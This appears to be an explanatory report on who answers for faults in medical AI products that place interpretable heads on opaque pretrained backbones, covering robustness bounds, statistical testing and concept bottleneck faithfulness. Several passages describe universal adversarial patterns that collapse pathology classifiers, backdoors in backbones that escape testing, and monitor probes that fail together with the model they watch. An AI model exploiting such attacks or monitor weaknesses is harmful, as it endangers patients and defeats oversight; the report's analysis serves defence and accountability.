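# Responsibility for interpretable heads built on opaque pretrained backbones

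## Backbones, heads and the companies that make them

Many machine-learning products consist of two parts with different makers. A large pretrained network, the backbone, turns an input such as an image into a list of numbers. A small model, the head, turns that list into a decision. The company that sells the product has often trained only the head, which can be simple enough for a person to follow every step. The backbone has hundreds of millions of weights, and nobody can follow its steps that way.

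Suppose a company wants to help hospitals find cancer on microscope slides. It downloads a pathology backbone that another organisation trained on images of stained tissue. It freezes the backbone, leaving its weights unchanged, and trains a linear head to flag tumour tissue. The head is sparse, meaning that all but a few of its weights are zero. The company sells the result to hospitals as "interpretable", which is an accurate description of the head.

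The company is invented, but products built on pretrained backbones exist. Tempus' *pFM* page lists a cancer detector, for research use only, that runs on a backbone named Virchow. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth that is built on a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). A foundation model is a large pretrained network that many products reuse. The tool is reportedly one of the first chest X-ray products built on one (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Authorised slide-reading software is still rare. Of the 51 FDA-authorised pathology AI devices that Shrestha (2026) counted up to April 2026, seven analyse scans of whole slides.

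### From a slide to a score

A scanned slide can contain billions of pixels, so software first cuts it into tiles. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026), each tile covers a square of tissue about 113 micrometres wide and enters the backbone as 224 by 224 pixels. The backbone's input, x, is therefore 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel.

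Most current pathology backbones are vision transformers. A vision transformer divides the tile into small patches, turns each patch into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and passes the vectors through many layers in which each one picks up information from the others. The output, as Banerjee (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, describes it, is one vector per patch plus a few summary vectors for the whole tile. A head that classifies tiles usually takes a summary vector as its input. This is the representation, z, and the backbone is the function f that produces it:

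z = f(x)

The four backbones in the breast-lesion study produce representations of 1,536 or 2,560 numbers.

Nobody chose what the coordinates of z stand for. Backbones of this kind learn without labels, and *OpenMidnight* (Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same tile. The student learns to match the teacher's output for a large crop when given only a small one, and to match the teacher's output at patches hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. One coordinate might follow the density of cell nuclei and another the shade of the stain, but most coordinates probably follow a mixture of properties.

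The head h takes over from there. A linear head multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum s into a probability:

y = h(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Suppose only three weights are nonzero, and that for one tile their products with the matching coordinates are 2.16, −0.36 and 1.05, with b = −1.5. Then s = 1.35 and y is about 0.79, so the product flags the tile as probable tumour. Anyone can check this arithmetic and see that the first coordinate contributed most, but the arithmetic doesn't show which feature of the tissue made it large. A head on a 1,536-number representation has at most 1,537 parameters, while the backbone UNI2, which produces representations of that length, has 681 million.

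In practice f also includes image preparation, which is easy to get wrong. The researchers on the breast-lesion study at first standardised the colours for all four backbones with the statistics for one of them, H-optimus-1. They later recomputed every result with each backbone's official recipe. A mistake like this changes z for every tile, and nobody would find it by reading the weights of h.

### Heads, probes and adapters

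A probe is a head that reads one property from a model's internal activations, often to serve as a monitor. For instance, a probe on a language model might detect whether a request is harmful. Pathology papers also use "linear probe" for any linear classifier on a frozen backbone, including the tumour detector above. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and only the use differs.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes how the backbone computes z while the backbone's original weights stay fixed. In the common low-rank version, a layer that multiplied by a large matrix W now multiplies by W + BA, where the thin matrices B and A hold the only trainable weights. The file containing W stays the same, but the backbone's function changes from f to f′, so the same tile yields a different z. A head trained on the old representations may no longer work.

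Full fine-tuning goes further and lets all of W change. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), the best linear head on a frozen backbone detected abnormal kidneys with an AUC of 0.605, while full fine-tuning reached 0.840. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing. The researchers concluded that a linear classifier on frozen features could not reach much of the useful signal, and they abandoned the frozen version. This is awkward for an interpretable product, because the extra accuracy comes from the part that nobody can read. Fine-tuning also blurs authorship, because f is no longer entirely the work of whoever released it but also of whoever fine-tuned it.

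### Why companies build this way

Developers often keep the encoder (another word for the backbone) frozen, mainly because labelled collections are small. A pathologist has to look at the tissue before a tile or slide can be labelled. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) explains that developers freeze the encoder because a network with hundreds of millions of adjustable weights can memorise a small collection.

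Training a head takes far less data and computation than training a backbone. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) trained simple linear heads on eight frozen backbones. With 2,620 labelled tiles, heads for telling tumour from normal lymph-node tissue reached AUCs between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the backbone. Computing the representations for the main study took about 15 hours on a graphics processor, and all 864 heads then trained in under half an hour on one ordinary processor. But on harder tasks with very few labels, some of Koyun's heads put every tile into the same class.

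Training the backbone costs more, although the price is falling. Training Midnight, an earlier pathology backbone, took 14 days on 32 high-end processors. Grandhi and colleagues surpassed it on most of their benchmark measures with 320 processor-hours, at an estimated cost of $800. They started from the weights of DINOv2, a general image model that Meta had already trained, and the estimate excludes the cost of that earlier training. In their tests on an earlier version of the model, the DINOv2 weights scored 0.74 on a set of pathology tasks before any pathology training, compared with 0.37 for random weights. By the end of training, the scores were 0.80 and 0.78, so starting from Meta's weights mostly saved time.

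The remaining reason is that the last step is readable. A hospital or a regulator can inspect a short list of weights, and some developers go further with a concept bottleneck model, which first scores human-named concepts and then decides from those scores alone. But much of the performance depends on the backbone. *CytoFormer* (2026) put the same type of linear head on seven frozen backbones and gave each the same cells. Although the heads were equally readable, the best backbone scored 87.0 on tumour cells and the runner-up 80.0, and on neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, the gap was 68.8 to 37.5.

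### Who makes each part, and what each can see

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. In the slide example, the upstream developer trains and releases the backbone, and the downstream developer trains the head and builds the product. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished product on people. One company can fill more than one role. Tempus, for example, offers both the Virchow backbones and applications built on them. The chain can also be longer, as with OpenMidnight, where Meta is upstream of the backbone's developer.

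The upstream developer can inspect the weights, training data and training code, but often cannot see what others build with the backbone. Tempus states on its page that its models need appropriate validation and, where the law requires it, market authorisation before clinical use.

The terms of release determine how much of the backbone a downstream developer can inspect. The narrowest access is through an API, a remote service that takes inputs and returns outputs without releasing the weights. A developer who can download the weights can run any test on them and trace any calculation. Whether the developer may use them for profit depends on the licence. Tempus offers the first Virchow under a permissive licence, Virchow2 under a non-commercial one, and the larger Virchow 2G only as a proprietary model. The company in the example could therefore build on the first Virchow without a special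 agreement, but could not sell a product built on the public release of Virchow2.

Developers who can get a backbone's weights often can't get its training data. Of the eleven pathology backbones that Grandhi and colleagues compared, five were trained on private slides: UNI2-H, Virchow, Virchow2, H-Optimus-0 and GigaPath. A sixth was trained to imitate one of those five. A downstream developer who wants to know which hospitals, scanners or patients shaped such a backbone has to rely on what its maker chose to disclose.

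The same gap exists outside medicine, and it has widened. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Documentation is also thin. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models on the site, in which 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% gave any information about bias. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, traced which models descend from which and found that model cards, the descriptions that accompany a release, tend to become shorter and more formulaic with each generation.

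Fuller disclosure would help, but it would not make f interpretable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) distinguishes transparency, which concerns documentation, from interpretability, which is a property of the model. Even if a developer publishes the architecture, data and weights of a backbone with billions of parameters, a person who inspects it directly will not understand how it works.

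The hospital sees the least of the system's internals. It has the score y, perhaps the head's weights, and whatever documentation came with the product. But it knows how its own patients' cases turned out, which neither developer knows by default.

### How many products rest on how few backbones

No public count of products by backbone seems to exist, so the evidence is indirect. Cen and colleagues come closest to mapping the whole industry. They gathered more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract which organisations supply, fund, own or work with one another. Among the 1,204 companies with ties that concern AI models, the best-connected tenth hold 84.6% of those ties. This is about as concentrated as if 28 equally connected companies held them all. Across all kinds of ties, the top tenth hold 80.0%, and concentration has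 generally risen since late 2023 even as more companies have entered.

These figures count reported ties, so a partnership announced in a press release counts as much as a backbone used in a thousand products. The searches also started from 36 large model providers, which probably makes those providers look more central than they are. But Cen and colleagues expect weighting companies by revenue to show more concentration.

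Hugging Face offers a more direct view of models built on other models, at least among those shared openly. In March 2026 it counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba (Hugging Face, 2026). By August the count was 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to figures that Constellation Research quotes from a later Hugging Face report. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that Alibaba's own number is above 300,000. The totals evidently depend heavily on how a derivative is defined, but all three put the number of models built on Qwen above 100,000.

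Downloads are similarly lopsided. Longpre and colleagues attribute 49.6% of all Hugging Face downloads to the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week, which are about 0.15% of the models on the site. Hugging Face gives the same percentage for just the 200 most downloaded models, but that popular figure is less well documented and looks wrong.

The evidence for pathology is only suggestive. A UNI model and Virchow2 appear in all five comparisons of pathology backbones described above, from OpenMidnight to Banerjee's. Researchers tend to test the best-known models, and research use is not the same as sales, but a company looking for a backbone would find much the same short list.

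A fault in a popular backbone can therefore reach many products. It might be an inherited bias, such as a dependence on the brand of scanner, or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone planted and that stays hidden until a particular pattern appears in the image. The head may be perfectly readable in either case. *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024), which presents an interpretable head for frozen backbones, acknowledges that an earlier family of such methods gives nonsensical explanations when the backbone performs poorly. This leaves open how much a claim about the head h is worth when nobody has examined the backbone f, and whether the organisation that trained f, the company that built on it or the hospital that used it should answer for its faults.

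## What a guarantee about the head covers

The company that sells the tumour detector can prove quite a lot about its head. It can show that the score always rises when a certain coordinate rises, for example, or that no change in z shorter than some length will flip a particular answer. Results like these are head-level guarantees, meaning properties of h that concern representations. The hospital cares about slides, though, and a sceptic might argue that such a guarantee gives it nothing:

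1. The product's output depends on the input x only through the representation z.
2. A property proved of h is a statement about vectors z.
3. Nobody knows anything about f on the inputs that matter.
4. Therefore nothing follows about inputs.

The sceptic is mostly right, but the conclusion is too strong.

### Testing the premises

Because y = h(f(x)), the image x affects the output y only through z = f(x). This holds as long as f includes everything that happens to the image before it reaches the head, and the head receives no other input, such as the patient's age or a second copy of the image. A developer can check both conditions by reading the product's code, without understanding the backbone.

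A guarantee about the head concerns vectors, but if it holds for every possible vector z, it holds for every z that the backbone f can produce, and so for every image. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, prove this for networks that help to steer cars. If no vector at a late layer leads to a dangerous output, the network is safe whatever the earlier layers do. But few useful properties hold for every z. A tumour detector has to answer "tumour" for some vectors and "no tumour" for others, and f determines which tiles produce which vectors.

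People usually know something about f. The company has run f on its labelled tiles and seen the results, but it has no rule that extends those results to a new tile.

With a head-level guarantee alone, the hospital therefore knows only what holds for every z. To know more, it needs a fact about f. The company can assume that fact, which gives a conditional guarantee, or test f and h together on real inputs, which gives a statistical one.

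### Conditional guarantees

A conditional guarantee has the form "if f has a certain property, then the product behaves well". Software engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) writes such a guarantee as ⟨A, M, P⟩, which means that component M satisfies property P whenever its surroundings satisfy assumption A. For the tumour detector, M is the head and A is an assumption about the backbone.

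Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to a network from Audi that computes from camera images where the car should go next. They ran the training images through it, recorded the range of values at a late layer, and tried to prove properties for all vectors in that range. They proved that the network's output never points far left when the road bends right, but couldn't prove that it never points straight ahead. Even the successful proof assumes that every camera image on the road produces values inside the recorded range, so they proposed a monitor that warns when one doesn't. The proof also assumes that a second trained network recognises right-hand bends perfectly.

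A conditional guarantee is still useful because it shows exactly what someone has to find out about f. For robustness, that is a single number.

### The robustness calculation

The tumour detector's answer changes when the sum s = w·z + b crosses zero. The distance from z to that boundary is the margin:

m = |w·z + b| / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If z moves by a vector r, then s changes by w·r, which is at most ‖w‖ times ‖r‖ in absolute value. The answer therefore can't change while ‖r‖ is smaller than m. The example tile had s = 1.35, so if ‖w‖ is 0.675, the margin is 2.

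This is a complete proof, but it is about changes in z. To say anything about changes in the tile, the company needs to know how far f can stretch them. The Lipschitz constant L, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define it, is a limit on that stretching:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

A change of length d in the tile then moves z by at most L × d, so the answer is guaranteed not to change if d is smaller than m/L. With m = 2, the protected distance is 0.4 when L = 5 and 0.004 when L = 500.

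Both distances are small for an image. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels. Shifting all 150,528 values in a tile by one level, which nobody would notice, is a change of length 1.52. The guarantee doesn't cover this change even when L = 5. When L = 500, it covers a one-level shift in a single colour value and nothing larger. If L is unknown, the proof about the head gives no protected distance.

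Finding a useful L for a large backbone is hard. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant of two functions in sequence is at most the product of their constants. For a network of 24 layers that each stretch changes by a factor of at most 1.5, the product is about 17,000. The true constant may be far smaller, but a proof can only use an established limit. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that numerical limits on standard pretrained networks are too loose to be informative. Developers can build networks with a small known L if they accept some loss of accuracy, but a company that downloads a finished backbone doesn't have that choice.

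Zhang and colleagues instead use the margin to decide which inputs to refuse. If an attacker's change of length d has flipped the answer, the new z must lie within L × d of the boundary, so a product that refuses every input with a smaller margin than this will catch every such attack. When L is unknown, they estimate it around each input. On a standard classifier of small photographs, their detectors refused every attack in the test, but the formal guarantee applied to only 62–82% of those attacks. At one attack size, a detector also refused 93.6% of unaltered images, which fell to 32.2% after the researchers retrained the classifier on attacked images.

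A large margin makes an answer stable whether it is right or wrong. If f maps a tumour tile to a point deep in the "no tumour" region, the proof shows that the wrong answer is stable.

### How much robustness passes from backbone to head

Since L usually can't be determined, researchers measure how far attacks move z. An attack is a small change to an input, chosen to cause an error. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

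Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that a linear head keeps its answer if an attack moves z by less than the margin. They then put linear heads for three tasks on a backbone trained to resist attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Ordinary accuracy was between 87% and 92% on all three tasks. Robust accuracy was 85.3% for photographs of scenes, where attacks moved z by 2.75 on average, 16% for small photographs of objects, where they moved it by 15.7, and 0% for pictures of clothing, where they moved it by 53.2. The average movement on ImageNet was 1.27. Nern and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from enlarging low-resolution images that look little like the training data. Whatever the cause, an upstream developer could truthfully advertise this backbone as robust, and a downstream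 developer could build a clothing classifier on it that fails under every attack in the test.

However, the margin condition is conservative. With another backbone, 42.2% of the object photographs withstood the attack, but only 13.4% met the condition. Every image that met it withstood the attack.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) compares making the backbone more robust with making the head more robust. It tests linear heads on three frozen speech backbones across four tasks, such as recognising keywords and identifying speakers. Accuracy was 67–97% on clean recordings and 0.5–7.5% under attack, even though the added noise was only about 3% as strong as the signal. Training the backbones to keep z stable raised robust accuracy by 46.4 percentage points on average, and then widening the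 margins of the heads added another 4.0. Most of the improvement came from changing the backbone, which downstream developers usually leave alone.

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the result closest to the tumour detector. The researchers trained linear heads on frozen pathology backbones to distinguish nine tissue types, then added one faint, fixed pattern to every test image. Accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath, although they had developed the pattern on a different backbone, UNI2-h. With UNI2-h, accuracy under the attack was 12.27%, close to guessing. The heads' weights did not change, so any list of them that a hospital had inspected would still have been accurate.

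Keeping the head secret wouldn't help much either. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 models on 21 families of public backbones. They found that an attacker who had only the backbone's weights did about as well as one who knew everything else about how the developer made the finished model.

Theory also gives a reason to expect robustness to come from pretraining. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies a simplified model that learns each new task from clean examples. Pretraining this model on attacked inputs lets it approach the best possible robustness on new tasks, which normal pretraining can't do even with unlimited data. Real backbones are much more complicated, so the theorem shows that the effect is possible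 but not how large it is in any product.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared eight image backbones. The backbones that lost the most accuracy under attack on ImageNet also tended to lose the most with new linear heads on other datasets (rank correlation 0.93). But when the heads were larger networks that outline objects in an image, every model lost about three quarters of its score or more under attack. Çağatan and colleagues think these attacks mainly hit the added networks. Even among linear heads, some amplified a disturbance in their input, z, more than others, at least under one simple attack.

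Full fine-tuning weakens the link further because it changes f. In the same study, the correlation fell to 0.12 for attacks tailored to each image but stayed at 0.88 for a single pattern added to all images. Fine-tuning can also raise or lower robustness. Nern and colleagues found that it raised robust accuracy on the clothing pictures from 0% to 63.5% with the ImageNet backbone, but lowered it on the object photographs from 42.2% to 3.9% with the other backbone. In pathology, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports smaller losses under attack for all seven backbones on 9 of 16 datasets. On one dataset, though, all seven became less accurate on ordinary images.

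These robust accuracies are all upper limits, because someone may find a better attack. One report gave 46.0% for a head on a frozen image-generation backbone, and a simple improvement to the test could cut this to 17.3%, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026).

### What a clean test shows

The company can test the detector end to end without a theory of how f or h works. Suppose it runs the detector on 3,000 labelled tiles and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

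If a model passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is at most 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n) with confidence c (*R-BED*, 2026). At 95% confidence, 29 clean tests are enough for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Small tests can easily miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 73.1% chance of passing a well-known set of 313 harmful prompts without a single failure. Very low rates are impractical to confirm by sampling, because a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs (*How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, 2026).

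The limit also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, which is more conservative and gives a limit of about 2.2% for 3,000 clean tests, instead of 0.1%. With either formula, the true rate could still be above the limit.

The tests also have to be independent, and tiles often are not. If the 3,000 tiles come from 30 patients, and all tiles from one patient tend to succeed or fail together, the company has closer to 30 tests. The limit is then about 9.5% of patients.

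An even larger problem is that the limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Hospitals differ in their stains, scanners and laboratory procedures. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tests backbones on data from 34 medical centres for this reason. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's tiles come from a scanner the company didn't test. The hospital can't infer anything about those tiles from the clean run, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 5.1%. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, which is also why a backdoor's trigger can escape a large and careful test.

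For ordinary use, this is the best of these guarantees because it covers what the hospital buys. But it doesn't depend on the head being readable, so a company with an unreadable head could run the same test and make the same claim.

### When two inputs share a representation

Suppose two tiles produce exactly the same z, but only one contains tumour. The head receives the same vector for both, so it gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. Any head would get one of the two tiles wrong, so no proof about h can rule out the error.

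Collisions of this kind must exist because there are far more possible tiles than possible representations. A tile of 150,528 colour values takes 1,204,224 bits to store, while a representation of 1,536 numbers at 32 bits each takes 49,152, so enormous numbers of tiles have to share a representation. But almost all of those tiles are noise that no microscope would produce, so the counting argument doesn't show that two real tiles with different diagnoses collide.

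In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) constructed pairs of images that have different correct answers but reach a model that answers questions about images as identical data. They used the step that shrinks an image before the model receives it. Shrinking replaces groups of pixels with weighted sums, so some patterns of change cancel out exactly. They made the two images differ by such a pattern, chosen to be visible and to change the correct answer. They proved that anything working from the shrunken data alone must score exactly 50% on the pair. The construction was possible in 17 of the 20 image-preparation set-ups they examined. Because the pairs were built deliberately, they don't show how often natural images collide in this way.

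Near-collisions are probably more common than exact collisions. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that if two representations differ at all, some classifier can separate them, so a near-collision doesn't make the task impossible. But a particular head can easily fail to separate them. With ‖w‖ = 0.675, two tiles whose representations are 0.01 apart have sums s that differ by less than 0.007. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports pairs of very different images with almost identical representations, which an unmodified model put in the same class.

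A backbone can also discard information that somebody later needs. When Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on the late layers of the Audi network to detect traffic in neighbouring lanes, the results were little better than chance. They suspect that the network had dropped this information because its own task didn't require it. A better classifier might have found some trace of it, but nobody could have found the problem by reading the head.

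### Properties that hold whatever the backbone does

The best case for head-level guarantees rests on properties that hold for every z, because these need no facts about f.

The most useful example is a limit on the output. Suppose a fixed rule after the head lets the product release at most 10% of slides without a pathologist's review. Then the product can wrongly release at most 10% of slides, even if the backbone is broken or malicious. If testing finds no errors in 3,000 independently sampled released slides, the limit on wrong releases falls to about 0.1% of released slides, or 0.01% of all slides, as long as future slides resemble the tested ones. A change of scanner could invalidate this lower limit, but the 10% cap would still hold.

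A head can also abstain when z is unfamiliar, as in the monitor that Cheng and colleagues proposed. This guarantees that the product never answers when z is outside the recorded range. Whether this limits harm again depends on f, which may map a strange image to a familiar z. The monitor and the head also share a backbone, so one fault can make both fail. If the head fails on 2% of inputs and the monitor on 5%, both fail on 0.1% only if the failures are independent. Without that assumption, the bounds in *R-BED* allow both to fail on as many as 2% of inputs. Probes that monitor language models have the same problem.

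Finally, a head can put zero weight on a direction in z. In the sparse tumour detector, 1,533 of the 1,536 coordinates have zero weight, so their values can't affect the score. If the brand of scanner influenced only those coordinates, the score would provably not depend on it. But f may also encode information about the scanner in the other three coordinates, and the head's weights can't show whether it does, because they don't determine what those coordinates represent.

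## What an interpretable head explains

The weights of the sparse tumour detector don't show what its three coordinates represent, so the company might give the head named inputs. Suppose it rebuilds the product so that each tile's score depends on "crowded nuclei", "irregular glands" and "dividing cells". A pathologist then gets a sentence such as "this tile is probably tumour, mainly because its nuclei are crowded" instead of a list of coordinates.

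A company that calls this product interpretable could be making any of three claims:

- A person can follow the arithmetic from the named scores to the answer.
- Each score tracks the concept in its name. "Crowded nuclei" is high for tiles with crowded nuclei and low for other tiles.
- Each score responds to the evidence a pathologist would look at. "Crowded nuclei" depends on the nuclei, and not on a shade of stain that often accompanies them.

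The company can establish the claim about arithmetic just by printing the weights. The claims about names and evidence also depend on the backbone f, and they can be false even when the arithmetic is clear. If all the slides with crowded nuclei in the company's collection came from a laboratory that stains darkly, a score that measured only darkness would look like a good score for crowded nuclei. It would fail on pale slides from another laboratory. The company could even prove, as a head-level guarantee, that a higher "crowded nuclei" score never lowers the tumour score, but the proof would be just as valid if that score measured darkness.

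### How concept bottleneck models work

The rebuilt product is a concept bottleneck model, in which the final layer turns concept scores into an answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) explains that this layer is usually linear and sparse, so a user can see how much each concept contributed. A user can also intervene by changing a concept score. If the product reports many dividing cells and the pathologist sees none, the pathologist can set that score to zero and get a new answer.

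The original models learned their concepts from images that people had annotated concept by concept. Few applications have such annotations, so many developers now start from a frozen backbone and get the concepts some other way. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study this kind, which researchers call post-hoc. The head h now has two stages, a concept layer p and a final layer g:

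z = f(x), c = p(z), y = g(c)

Building one typically takes four steps:

1. The developer chooses the concepts, often by asking a language model which features distinguish the classes.
2. The developer obtains labels for each concept. They come either from a separate image collection that people have already annotated, or from a vision-language model such as CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. CLIP turns both the image and the phrase "crowded nuclei" into vectors, and the similarity of the two vectors serves as the label.
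3. The developer trains p to reproduce these labels from z.
4. The developer freezes p and trains g to predict the diagnosis.

A person can read g, but p is no easier to read than an ordinary head. If p is linear, each concept has its own 1,536 weights, which show no more about the tissue than the first tumour detector's weights did. When the labels come from CLIP, the concept names also depend on a second large network that the company didn't build.

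### Why nonsense concepts can score well

Developers usually judge these models by the accuracy of their final answers. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a common design, this accuracy barely depends on the concepts. If p and g are both linear, the model multiplies z by one matrix and then by another. This is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, so the model is a plain linear head written in two steps.

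Suppose the representation has only two coordinates and the best linear head computes s = 3z₁ + z₂. For a tile with z = (2, 1), s is 7. If "crowded nuclei" is defined as z₁ + z₂ and "irregular glands" as z₁ − z₂, the tile scores 3 and 1 on these concepts, and a final layer with weights 2 and 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If the concepts are replaced with two arbitrary mixtures, z₁ + 3z₂ and 2z₁ + z₂, the tile scores 5 and 5, and weights of −0.2 and 1.6 also give 7. Both final layers give s for every tile, so training can recover the best head from either pair of scores, whatever the developer names them.

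Tapli and colleagues tested linear models on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The models classified more than 85% of the photographs correctly whether the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. With the legal terms, the explanation for how a model classified a photograph of an animal could therefore be the photograph's score for "jurisprudentes".

They recommend a non-linear step between z and the concept scores, which makes the choice of concepts matter. The non-linear model reached 85.5% accuracy with relevant concepts, and its accuracy fell by roughly 25 percentage points with random words. But it must still have classified around 60% of the photographs correctly with random words, compared with 1% for guessing.

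Schmalwasser and colleagues explain how so much information gets through. A trained backbone's representations tend to lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than z has coordinates. If the surface is flat and has m dimensions, m random measurements of z are generally enough to locate z on it. The final layer can then solve for z and apply the ordinary classifier. This works even if a non-linear function squashes each measurement, as long as the function is reversible and the final layer is flexible enough to reverse it.

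Adding random concepts raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, towards that of a model without a bottleneck. Models with real concept names did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones.

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the answer that the concepts' names don't express. Debole and colleagues illustrate it with photographs of celebrities. A model predicting gender might encode the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team's name is a useful clue. The final layer would be accurate and easy to read, but its explanation would be misleading.

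### Testing the names directly

Since accuracy on the task can't show whether the names are right, Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness without it. A concept layer p is faithful if it minimises the expected error

E[loss(p(f(x)), c*)]

where c* is the true list of concepts in image x, and the average runs over images from the actual task. A faithful score equals the expected value of the true label for that image. This tests the claim about names, but not fully the claim about evidence. If dark stain and crowded nuclei always occurred together in the task, a score for darkness would count as faithful.

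Applying the definition requires images whose concepts are known for certain, so the test used synthetic pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes. It measured accuracy first with the final layer that the developer would normally train, and then with that layer replaced by the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes. With the second method, accuracy depended on whether "red", "striped" and "square" represented those concepts.

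| Labels for training the concept layer | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with trained final layer | Accuracy with names taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, on images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct, on visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| 25% random errors, on images from the task | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| From CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| From DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
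| From Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All six trained models are almost perfect at the task, so a developer who checked only them would find nothing wrong. But when the names are taken literally, the worst model scores barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing.

The drop to 21% comes from a shift in the concept data. The concept layer learned "striped" from images such as abstract patterns, where it was 98% accurate, and was then applied to stripes on small objects. A pathology company would run the same risk if it trained a concept layer to recognise "crowded nuclei" in textbook pictures and then applied it to scanned slides.

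Schmalwasser and colleagues show how to check for this without concept labels from the task. The developer trains a classifier to distinguish the two image collections by their representations. If the classifier has error rate ε, the distance between the collections is about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. By an established theorem, the error on the task is at most the error on the concept collection, plus half this distance, plus terms for sample size and for how well any one rule could fit both collections. In the researchers' comparisons, the correlation between the distance and the actual error was above 0.9, but they compared only four synthetic collections, so it may be lower for real slides.

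Machine-made labels cause a different problem because their mistakes can be systematic. Random mistakes mostly cancel out in training, which is why a model whose labels were 25% wrong still scored 98%. But if the labelling network labels a boat as present whenever there is water, p learns to do the same. The damage depends on whether the label errors correlate with z, as they did for machine-made labels.

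Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description, produced the 4% result even though the concept layer was right about 85% of individual concepts. The 85% figure is probably high because any one object lacks most of the concepts, so a layer that rarely detects anything is usually right. The test was harsh for a network trained on natural photographs. Debole and colleagues found that Grounding DINO's labels had 97% precision and 90% recall on photographs of birds, but 18% and 64% on computer-generated images of simple objects.

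The proposed check for systematic errors is less convincing than the one for shifted data. It ranks labelling networks by how strongly their errors correlate with the backbone's activations, with the lowest correlation first. Grounding DINO ranks first at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155, but the model built from Grounding DINO's labels did by far the worst when the names had to be right. That model was also trained by a different method from the other two, so its labels may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a developer shouldn't choose a labelling network by this correlation alone.

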